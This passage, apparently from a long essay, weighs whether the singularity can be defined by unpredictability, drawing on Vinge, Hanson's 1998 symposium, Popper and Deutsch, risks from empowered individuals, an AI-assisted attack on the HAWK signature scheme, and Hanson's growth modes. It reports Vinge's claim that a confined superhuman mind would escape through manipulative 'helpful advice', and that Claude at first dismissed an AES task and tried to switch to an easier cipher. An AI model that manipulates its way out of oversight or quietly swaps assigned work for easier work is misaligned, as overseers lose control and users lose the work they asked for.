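| Unforeseeable by a particular observer | A grandmaster's next move, for a beginner | Becoming a better player, or asking one |

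Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of an air conditioner. A medieval reader shown a drawing of one might not recognize it as a way to cool a room, because he doesn't know the physical laws it relies on. Failing to recognize a solution when shown it is a worse kind of ignorance than failing to think of it.

Even an event that is unknowable in principle may have knowable effects. Transpolitica gives the example of a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a radioactive trigger. We know the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen. So if we define the singularity by unpredictability, we have to say which facts about the future we can't predict.

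Vinge's 1993 essay distinguishes "weakly superhuman" minds, which merely think faster than ours, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which would be more than that. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. We could in principle follow a slowed-down record of a weakly superhuman mind's thoughts, but a strongly superhuman mind's thoughts might be incomprehensible even then. Vinge thought our best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind, which is odd because he had just described the singularity as an opaque wall. He nevertheless predicted minds that would exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth, and copy and merge parts of themselves.

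### Losing to a stronger chess player

Suppose a club chess player plays Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She can be very confident that she will lose, even though she can't always predict its next move. If she could, as Arbital points out, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves she predicted for it.

Arbital introduces an imaginary second program, RandomBlue, to show that these two forecasts are separate. At every turn, the player writes down how likely she thinks each of Deep Blue's possible moves is. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea, she gives each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. She becomes more worried when Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely,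 because the move probably has a strength she missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

She can predict the result because she knows what Deep Blue is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict a single turn, but he is sure that they will arrive. One reader of the essay replied that this isn't strange, because we can make the same kind of prediction about a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we know what the temperature will be without knowing when the heating will come on.

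In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if its goals are known. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the proof, which is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

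This proof shows at most that no unaided person can predict every decision exactly, which is much weaker than showing that the future is unknowable in principle. Someone who ran a second copy of the system could predict its decisions without being any more intelligent, because the copy would compute them. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance. The proof also doesn't rule out forecasts of results, since the club player can forecast her defeat without knowing the next move.

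The chess example also suggests why fiction was a misleading guide. A novelist has to write a superhuman character's actual plans and remarks, which are like the individual moves in a chess game. Even if Campbell was right that nobody can do that convincingly, a forecaster might still be able to predict the result.

Vinge made a forecast of this kind in 1993. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge replied that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would escape, though he couldn't say what the advice would be.

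Chess is a favourable case for prediction, though, because both players know the rules and the goal never changes. With a superhuman mind in the real world, people might not know its goal, and they wouldn't know all the rules, because nobody has a complete theory of physics or human psychology.

### Who is it that can't see?

If unpredictability depends on the observer, the same events may be a singularity for one person but not for another. Kurzweil reached that conclusion about people who enhance their minds. Alexander Chislenko, an artificial intelligence researcher who took part in a 1998 debate about Vinge's idea, thought the word "singularity" obscured this dependence on the observer. He preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer, can be approached from many places, and moves away as one approaches it.

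Chislenko observed that every prediction is made by someone, about certain quantities, a certain time ahead. He thought the singularity had "already arrived" for most people, who had never tried to understand how technology and society were changing together. A future of ever smarter people and machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. Large research organizations, however, might have more accurate models of the whole system than anyone had ever had.

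*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives a fuller account of the two sides. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, imagines a society of software minds running on computers that keep getting faster. He calls these minds insiders and the biological humans who watch them outsiders.

The outsiders soon stop contributing and can only watch what Hutter describes as a massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter. For a while they can record it and study the recordings in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. If the insiders lived a thousand times faster than we do, a recording of what they did in one of our days would take almost three years to watch at a pace we could follow. Eventually, the outsiders' recording equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistical properties such as heat. Hutter doubts that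 they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He also argues from information theory that an efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise.

The insiders have inventions, fashions and art, much as we do. If their thoughts and everything around them sped up by the same factor, they would not notice an explosion. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if insiders don't notice it and outsiders can't recognize it.

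The noise in this example is again relative to the observer, because an insider with the right decoder can read it. Outsiders could still foresee some things that matter greatly to them, even without understanding the software society's thoughts. Hutter expects that if this society expands into more and more matter, it will compete with biological humans for resources and eventually overtake them, however fast they flee.

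A definition based on unpredictability therefore has to specify whose predictions fail. The most natural choice is the best-informed people without enhanced minds. If the definition required only that the average person be bewildered, Chislenko would be right that the singularity has already happened.

### The symposium of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Vinge noted in his reply that critics usually doubted whether machines could match human minds at all. This group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would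 be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called unpredictability "a very strong claim". It means that we don't know much about the world after the singularity and that nobody can find out. Bostrom argued that if we believed this, we would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity, since we couldn't anticipate the effects of our actions. He thought it unfortunate that people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it tends to create "a mental block". Hanson agreed, and quoted a remark by Anders Sandberg, another contributor, that appeals to the unknowable end an inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does.

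Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. His main argument was that people will create the superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values, and its advanced technology will let it reshape the world to match them. To forecast the result, we would have to work out what values its creators are likely to have. Bostrom thought there might be only a few plausible candidates, each leading to its own end state.

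This extends the chess argument to the whole world, with the creators' intentions replacing the rules that define winning. It works only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might fail, but he called that a serious mistake, and his forecast assumed that nobody would make it. If they did fail, people would know that the machine was very good at achieving something, but not what. His example was a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he couldn't see why anyone would build it.

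He conceded that even if we knew the goal, we might not be able to calculate which arrangement of matter would best achieve it, or imagine what living in it would be like. But he pointed out that failing to imagine something is different from failing to predict it.

Hanson criticized the comparison of humans with goldfish, which Vinge had used to explain why we could never understand our successors. The comparison assumes that minds can be ranked and that none can understand a mind ranked far above it. Hanson thought the important difference was between minds that can think abstractly and minds that can't. In his view, goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, while people can reason about many kinds of mind, including ones more capable than our own. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, compared the gap between us and a superhuman mind to the gap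 between a small computer and a large one, and saw no reason to believe it would be like the gap between a wristwatch and a computer.

These arguments address the idea that we couldn't understand the future even if someone described it to us, but they don't completely refute it. A small computer needs enough memory and time to run every program that a large one can, and people have limited amounts of both. Hanson answered that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any individual.

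In the open debate, Hal Finney, a programmer, asked how badly lower animals really do at predicting humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people with nets. Lice and cockroaches have long prospered around humans. They know nothing about our thoughts, but their behaviour embodies a model of us that serves their purposes. By analogy, we might correctly predict the few things about superhuman minds that affect us most. The dodo is a less encouraging example, because its model of large animals served it well only until sailors arrived.

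Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall. He also pointed out that Vinge had arrived at the wall by applying present-day concepts of mind to the future. If those concepts could show that our successors would be very different from us, they might also show something about how they would differ.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event is predictable to some degree whenever we have grounds to give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. For example, nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole. By this standard, the future after the singularity would be completely unpredictable only if we had to treat every possibility as equally likely.

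Nielsen thought that physics and computer science already rule out many possibilities, and these limits would apply to a superhuman mind too. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a faster-than-light signal could be used to communicate with the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever send one. In 1982, two groups of researchers used principles that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have also proved that some problems take impractically long to solve.

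We can use limits of this kind to rule things out, but they leave an enormous range of possibilities. Nielsen wasn't sure that we could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people want to know about. His argument refutes the claim that we can know nothing, but someone could accept all of it and still have no idea whether there will be governments or people.

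In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that people might plausibly create superhuman intelligence within a few years of further progress, and that the advances that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, whose more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible to him. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part much like ours, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, though. In a message to the mailing list, he added that his two claims left the form of the posthuman world entirely open and that he enjoyed speculating about it.

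### Is the stock market a singularity?

Whereas Bostrom thought unpredictability was too much to claim, the computer scientist Nick Szabo later objected that it was too common to be worth a name. He wrote that if a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. He also asked what was new about an unpredictable future, since futurists have always been bad at predicting it.

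The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had described something similar in 1873, in an essay that Transpolitica quotes. He used "singular points" for situations in which an influence too small to notice determines which of several very different outcomes occurs. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". At such a point, he wrote, prediction becomes impossible. But history contains many of these points, and Maxwell did not suggest that one of them would divide it into two eras.

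Szabo's examples are partly predictable. Investors don't know which shares will rise tomorrow, but they know roughly how much prices vary and that shares have tended to gain value over the long run. We can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but we can rule out a blizzard. Szabo's objection still holds against a definition that requires only that something important be unpredictable. For example, hardly anyone in the 1440s, when Gutenberg was developing his printing press, could have described a society in which most people read.

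An unpredictability definition is therefore either false or too broad. It is false if it means that we can know nothing about what follows the singularity. If it means only that we can't foresee some important things, it is true of every year in history and so doesn't single out any of them. Hanson thought Vinge had ended up with the weaker claim. Ten days into the mailing-list debate, he gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

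### How far foresight falls, and how suddenly

The best way out of the dilemma is to treat foresight as a matter of degree and define a singularity as a large, sudden drop in it. Vinge's later phrase "less knowable" also suggests a matter of degree, but he never said how large or how sudden the drop would be.

Nielsen's election example shows how one might measure a fall in predictability. With two candidates and no information, a forecaster gives each a 50% chance, and her uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the polls justify giving one candidate a 95% chance, her uncertainty drops to 0.29 bits, so the polls have removed 71% of it. If they justify only 60%, they have removed just 3%. A fall from 71% to 3% on a single question would be a setback for pollsters, but a similar fall on most of the questions people care about would be a break in history, even if no forecast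 had become strictly impossible.

We can measure suddenness with the prediction horizon, the point in time beyond which a given observer can't usefully forecast. In Hanson's fog, the horizon stays about the same distance ahead as the years go by. A wall stands at a fixed date, so it gets a year closer every year. Suppose people can normally make useful forecasts 20 years ahead, and there is a wall in year 50.

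| Year | Years of foresight with fog alone | Years of foresight with fog and a wall in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 49 | 20 | 1 |

Until year 30, the fog hides the wall and the two cases look the same. After that, foresight shrinks from twenty years to one in less than two decades. This difference offers an answer to Szabo. The horizon for picking individual shares has always been very short, so a market that nobody can beat is fog. Vinge's account of science fiction, in which writers' range shrank from millions of years to the near future, describes an approaching wall. His evidence is weak because it comes from novelists, but it concerns whether the horizon is shrinking, which is what distinguishes a wall from fog.

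The result of this measure could depend on which questions are chosen. Forecasts of eclipses would hardly change, and forecasts of fashion would still be poor, so a fair test would need a list of questions fixed in advance, covering matters such as population, economic growth and who governs. The forecasters would also have to be honest about their uncertainty, because confident but wrong forecasts would look like foresight until the events happened.

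Suddenness was also the real point of disagreement between Vinge and Hanson. Once Vinge settled for "qualitatively less understandable", Hanson had few objections. He noted that most thoughtful people already accept that superhuman machines may well appear within the next billion years, and that we can hardly imagine what our descendants will be like by then. Vinge's radical claim was that such machines would appear within a few decades and, within a few years after that, make the world very hard for us to imagine.

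Vinge supported this with his argument that faster minds produce faster progress, and Hanson raised two difficulties. First, progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become faster. Second, computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress had barely risen. Finney answered that computers might have been too weak to matter so far, and would begin to matter once their total power exceeded that of human brains.

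Max More, a philosopher who also took part, thought a superintelligence would still need money and the cooperation of slow human organizations, so even its sudden arrival would change the world gradually. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, forecasters would have time to revise their models, and their prediction horizon might never shrink much.

Such a measure does not depend on what causes the fall in predictability. If people of ordinary intelligence invented something that made forecasts of population, politics and the economy fail together within a few years, that would count as a singularity by this measure but not by Vinge's definition.

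## Could more powerful humans make the future unpredictable?

A broader definition than Vinge's treats a singularity as any point at which humans gain so much power to act that the future becomes fundamentally unpredictable. They don't have to be more intelligent than people are now, as long as their tools let them do far more and do it much faster.

This definition has no recognized author or standard form. Philosophers of science, writers on dangerous technology and a few bloggers have each supplied parts of it. The closest match may be a 2011 book review on the website Fourmilab. The reviewer uses "singularity" for an event after which nobody could predict the future from what came before. A chemist from another planet could have forecast the composition of the Earth's early oceans very well, but not the beetles and dinosaurs that followed the first replicating cell. The reviewer also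 counts two later events as singularities, when human minds became able to explain anything and the Enlightenment. The reviewer expects that by the end of this century wealthy individuals, and then everybody, will be able to launch self-copying probes that could remake the galaxy.

The Enlightenment is a better example of the broader notion than the evolution of the human mind, because Europeans in 1750 had much the same brains as Europeans in 1350. The evolution of the human mind is a poor example because it produced a more intelligent creature.

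Other writers emphasize power more than unpredictability. Fabius Maximus' blog post *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) lists fire, farming and writing as past singularities, which gave people power over their surroundings, control over their food and a way to accumulate knowledge. But power can also improve foresight. Veitas and Weinbaum point out in *A World of Views* (2014) that farming was a much more predictable way to get food than hunting and gathering. The broader notion therefore needs an argument that connects power with unpredictability.

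### Popper and Deutsch on knowledge

The best-known argument of this kind is older than most writing about singularities. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, published it in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he was attacking Marxists and others who claimed to know the laws of history. It has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
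2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the course of history.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions have to accept the first step. The second step needs more support. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who follows Popper, explained it in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker. Suppose someone in 1900 had tried to forecast how people would produce energy. Scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew it could be a source of power. To predict nuclear power, the forecaster would have needed to know what physicists found out later, but then that knowledge would already have existed in 1900.

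Deutsch adds that learning of one discovery in advance wouldn't have helped much. A forecaster in 1900 who learned that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that people would stop burning so much fossil fuel and that there would be no global warming. That forecast would have failed because nobody knew then that an environmental movement would turn many people against nuclear energy. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas as knowledge too, and he thinks even false theories contain some knowledge.

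Deutsch still accepts some forecasting. Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of his 2011 book, describes his distinction between prediction, which is rationally based on present knowledge, and prophecy, which ignores knowledge that people have yet to create. Our descendants might one day decide to move Mars, but we can predict its orbit because moving it would take extreme changes in the human condition. However, in a sentence from the book that Zender quotes in online notes, Deutsch makes the more sweeping claim that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events.

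This goes further than the example of nuclear power justifies. It shows that we can't know what a discovery will be before someone makes it, but we can often predict that someone will make one. Each year, doctors can reasonably expect an updated flu vaccine without knowing its composition. Kurzweil forecasts the price of computing in the same way, without saying which design will succeed. Mises Wire, a website on economics and philosophy, mentions the related objection that Marx described tendencies rather than making unconditional predictions. A tendency may continue through many discoveries that nobody foresaw.

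A more serious problem for the broader notion is that Popper's argument applies to every society that invents things. Walker asked Deutsch whether someone in Ming China could have predicted the future of their civilization better than an American can today. Deutsch answered that people in a static society can predict that their great-great-grandchildren will suffer from the same diseases, and they will be right until something destroys the society, as has happened to almost all such societies. But in a dynamic society, he said, "given that your society is going to survive, the future is opaque".

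If that is right, the West's future has been unpredictable for centuries, and giving people more power would not make it newly unpredictable. Popper's argument also applies equally to a society that makes one important discovery a century and to one that makes a hundred a day. Anyone who expects a new loss of predictability has to explain how the extra power would cause it.

### What extra power adds

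New tools could let more people act on a large scale, increase the effect of each act, and leave everyone else less time to respond.

The number of people matters because forecasters can study a few decision-makers individually, but not a million. In October 1962, someone trying to predict whether there would be a nuclear war had to think mainly about Kennedy, Khrushchev and a few advisers and officers.

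Large numbers often make forecasting easier, though. Suppose a million drivers each have a 5% chance of an accident next year, independently of one another. An insurer can't predict which drivers will crash, but the total will almost certainly be within 2% of 50,000. The insurer can rely on the average because no single accident has much effect on the total. If one driver could cause more damage than all the others combined, the average would be of little use. So a larger number of people who can act makes the future harder to predict mainly when a single act can also have a very large effect.

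Small causes have occasionally had large effects throughout history. Transpolitica quotes one of Maxwell's examples, "the little spark which kindles the great forest", but a spark only does that if the forest is dry. Someone with a powerful enough tool could have a large effect without waiting for an unstable situation.

Whether other people can contain the effects depends on how much time they have to respond. Suppose the authorities need three weeks to deal with a new kind of harm. If the harm doubles every week, it will be eight times as large when they act, but if it doubles every day, it will be about two million times as large. This is one reason writers on the subject worry about machines that copy themselves.

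Veitas and Weinbaum describe how people's power to change their environment could outgrow their ability to predict it. When people understand their environment better, they can change it more effectively, but the changed environment is harder to understand, so they need new models, which let them change it further. Veitas and Weinbaum think our models are now falling behind, making society less stable and less predictable. Their example, financial markets and the global economy, is not very convincing because markets were hard to predict long before the present acceleration. They also allow that people who lived through the seventeenth-century scientific revolution may have had a similar experience.

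### One chance in a million

The chance that someone does something drastic, such as releasing an engineered plague, rises with the number of people who are able to. Suppose N people are able to, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any year. Each person's chance of not doing it is then 0.999999. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does it that year is 0.999999^N, so the chance of at least one drastic act is 1 − 0.999999^N.

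| People able to act | Chance of at least one act in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | virtually certain |

The top and bottom rows differ only in how many people have the tool. Each person is no more dangerous or intelligent in the bottom row than in the top one.

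The table also shows that danger and unpredictability are different things. A drastic act becomes more likely as the tool spreads, but whether one will happen next year is hardest to predict when the number of capable people is neither very small nor very large. A forecaster who predicts no drastic act will be right 999 times in 1,000 if there are 1,000 capable people, and one who predicts at least one act will almost never be wrong if there are ten million. The forecaster's uncertainty is about 0.01 bits with 1,000 people, 0.95 bits with a million (nearly as much as for a coin toss), and less than 0.001 bits with ten million. Even when an act is almost certain, it may still be impossible to foresee who will act, when, and what the world will be like afterwards.

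The assumption that people act independently is unrealistic, because they copy one another, read the same instructions and share grievances. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 nobody would consider a drastic act, but in the remaining year a crisis raises everyone's chance to one in 10,000. The average is still one in a million per person per year. With a million capable people, the chance of at least one act in any given year falls from 63% to about 1%, but a crisis year would bring about a hundred acts on average, which might be far more than any government could handle. With 1,000 people, the yearly chance is about 0.1% whether or not they act independently.

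People may also respond in ways that reduce the risk. After one attack, for example, governments would probably restrict the tool, which would make a second attack less likely. The calculation leaves this out because it uses the same chance for everyone in every year.

Deutsch would object to the one-in-a-million figure. He told Walker that we can calculate the chance of being hit by a rock from the asteroid belt because we have good explanations of how those rocks move. But he rejected figures such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Nobody has a comparable explanation of who will want to release a plague. The figure in the example is invented, so we can use it to show how the risk depends on the number of people, but not to estimate the real risk.

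### Can defences keep up?

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the danger of powerful individuals widely known in a 2000 essay for *Wired*. According to *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Joy thought that the likely technologies of the twenty-first century, including engineered plagues, might end humanity. He argued that small groups could use these technologies with only the necessary knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons take rare materials and a large industrial effort to build. He therefore wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Joy also feared robots more capable than people, so only part of his essay concerns empowered humans.

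The science-fiction writer David Brin had raised the same problem two years earlier, in his contribution to Hanson's symposium on Vinge. He wrote that the means of mass destruction, "from A-bombs to germ warfare", were spreading quickly among nations, groups and individuals, and he thought we would all be doomed unless sanity and wisdom grew rapidly. Brin believed that a singularity was very likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", but that is only a reason to hope for one and doesn't show that it will happen. He saw the spread of destructive power as a danger that a singularity might save us from, whereas on the broader notion that spread could itself be a singularity.

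Bostrom later made this worry more precise with his vulnerable world hypothesis. As Walker summarizes it, at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless governments adopt extraordinary preventive policing or global governance. Destructive technology gets cheaper, and because people's motives vary, a few will always be reckless or malevolent enough to use it. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or useful, but one day we may draw a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilization that discovers it.

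This hypothesis about vulnerability leads to a rather confident forecast. If civilization has drawn a black ball and taken no precautions, we should expect it to be destroyed, even though we can't say by whom. This is like the chess player's forecast that she will lose to Deep Blue. The future would be unpredictable mainly if we didn't know whether the next ball was black or whether the precautions would work.

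Deutsch rejects both the hypothesis and the remedy, which he calls "a recipe for totalitarianism". He thinks the urn is misleading because each useful discovery reduces the number of black balls. Fundamental science in particular protects us from dangers we don't yet know about. A few people may be able to work on destroying civilization, but many more can work on countermeasures. He adds that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilization, while many civilizations could have survived with slightly more, for example about hygiene or irrigation.

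The historical record is weak support, because none of those civilizations had the technologies that worry Bostrom. Deutsch doesn't rely on it, since he thinks the future never simply resembles the past. His point about countermeasures is better, but having more defenders than attackers helps only if defence is roughly as easy as attack and the defenders have enough time. Thousands of microbiologists might need months to produce a vaccine for a disease that one could release in an afternoon. Deutsch himself says we are probably not doing enough to prepare for man-made pandemics.

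Brin's answer was mutual accountability. He argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on open flows of information, which let people hold one another to account. He thought a world with very powerful technology could not last without a matching improvement in accountability. Monitoring by fellow citizens is therefore an alternative to the policing that Deutsch fears.

In the worked example, monitoring that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would reduce the yearly chance of a drastic act among a million capable people from 63% to 1%. If a tenth of those people accounted for nine-tenths of the risk, a licensing system that kept the tool from that tenth would reduce the chance to about 10%. These gains disappear if access to the tool keeps spreading. With a hundred times as many capable people, the yearly chance would be 63% again even if monitoring still stopped 99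 of every 100 attempts.

Strong central policing makes the future depend less on how ordinary people behave and more on the choices of the few who control the police. Forecasters might find those few easier to study, but a single change of leader could alter everyone's future. Power makes the future less predictable only to the extent that it grows faster than people's ability to restrain its use, and nobody can tell whether that is happening from the power of the tools alone.

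### When does an empowered human become superhuman?

The people in these examples so far have had better tools but ordinary minds, yet some tools help people think. Vinge called using such tools to reach superhuman intelligence "intelligence amplification". He expected it to be much easier than building an artificial mind, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He thought that any improvement in people's ability to find or share information was in some sense an improvement on natural intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test.

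If he was right, people with computers already had superhuman test scores in 1993. Nobody thinks the singularity happened then, so superhuman scores can't be enough for a singularity. The superhuman intelligence that matters here has to clearly exceed the best human minds at most intellectual tasks. Because tools can improve gradually, there may be no particular moment when a person using them reaches that level.

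One useful test is whether the person can still follow the work. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster but does nothing she can't understand, since she could do every sum by hand given enough time. If someone instead states a goal and a machine gives her a plan she could neither have devised nor checked, the two may be superhuman together, but it would be odd to call the person herself superhuman.

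Chess shows that the human's contribution to a human-computer team can shrink even if the two still work together in the same way. Vinge suggested letting such teams enter tournaments to find out how much better they could be than either alone. Kasparov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and for some years a good human partner could improve on a program's play. Programs have since become so strong that the human adds very little.

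Some forms of amplification would change the mind itself. Vinge proposed experiments that would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to complex simulated neural structures. He also wanted networks that would let people work together so closely that one could regard the group as a single "combination organism". Such a group might count as one superhuman mind, several empowered humans, or both.

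Which of these descriptions is right matters for Vinge's definition but not for the broader notion, under which the effect on the future counts wherever the thinking takes place. The reasons prediction fails could still differ. Forecasters know a good deal about human ambition, fear and loyalty, and an amplified human would presumably start out with those motives.

That familiarity is only partly reassuring. A reader of Vinge's draft told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that humans have inherited a tendency to see competition as a matter of life and death, and thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

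### The attack on HAWK

A recent case in cryptography is close to this borderline. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by the AI company Anthropic on July 28, 2026, reports that an Anthropic researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000.

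HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It starts with a highly structured lattice and disguises it, and an attacker has to work out how the disguised version matches the original. Earlier researchers had proved that a kind of hidden symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether one could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, and Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that an attacker can use it to recover the secret key by solving a standard lattice problem in about n/2 dimensions, where n is the number in the version's name. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work falls from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure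 as its designers intended.

The human researcher seems to have contributed little to the mathematics. Anthropic says the researcher has a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use to check them. The key idea came from two copies of the model. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed.

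A second project announced on the same day shows that a human could contribute ambition even when the model supplies the ideas. Another researcher asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude at first refused to take the problem seriously because experts had already studied AES so thoroughly, and later it tried to switch to an easier cipher. The researcher gave almost no technical help but kept sending it back to the problem with short messages. Claude then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

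HAWK's designers give reasons to doubt that the surprise came from a superhuman machine. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working with a colleague on an attack, believes that only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later that week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, similarly says that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and succeeded by applying well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

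The machine therefore produced the surprising idea, but the idea was not beyond human ability. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a non-specialist could reach it first, in under three days of work. The non-specialist fits the description of an empowered human fairly well, but relied on the tool for nearly all of the specialist thinking. If HAWK is typical, forecasters can't predict what people will do next without knowing what their machines can do, even when those machines are no better than the best human experts.

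The attack increased the number of people who could find such a flaw, but only among those with access to an unreleased model and $100,000 to spend. Its effects were limited because nobody was using HAWK to protect real communications. The designers also had time to respond, because Anthropic told them in June, weeks before the announcement. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29 after confirming the result. NIST holds open competitions so that people can find flaws like this one before anyone depends on the scheme. Observers could reasonably expect some candidates to fail, though they couldn't say which. An attacker who found a comparable flaw in a system already in use, and told nobody, would leave its users with no time to prepare.

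## Were farming and industry earlier singularities?

If a singularity doesn't require a superhuman mind, some may have already happened. The most likely candidates are the change from foraging to farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. Hanson, the economist who organized the 1998 symposium, calls both of them singularities in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. He uses the word for "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change. This definition concerns growth. Anyone who simply extended the old trend would have been wrong, but the definition leaves open whether a better forecaster could have predicted the change.

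### Hanson's growth modes

The statistical work behind the article is about ten years older. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of total world output over the last two million years. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so the economist Brad De Long had worked it out from population estimates, assuming that most people lived near subsistence and that extra output therefore meant more people rather than richer ones. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about 500,000 people 750,000 years ago.

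He modelled this history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In the simplest version, each mode grows exponentially, and world output is the sum of the modes. A fast mode can start too small to notice and still overtake a slow one. Suppose a farming economy of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years, and an industrial sector of one unit doubles every 15. In the first year, the industrial sector raises overall growth only from 0.077% to 0.082%. After about 150 years, it is as large as the farming economy.

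The 2008 article gives rounded figures for the three economic eras. The last column here follows from the doubling times.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before | Growth over a 70-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | | 0.02% |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times as fast | 5.5% |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times as fast | 25-fold |

The foraging figure is based only on population. The population grew from 10,000 people to about 4 million over two million years, which is 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years.

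Hanson then asks what would happen if growth jumped by a similar factor again. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. The article instead gives "a week to a month", which fits a shorter starting doubling time. In the statistical model Hanson prefers, growth modes can help or displace one another, and the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy was growing more slowly than that in 2000 because it was only about halfway through the transition to that mode. Applying the earlier jumps to 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

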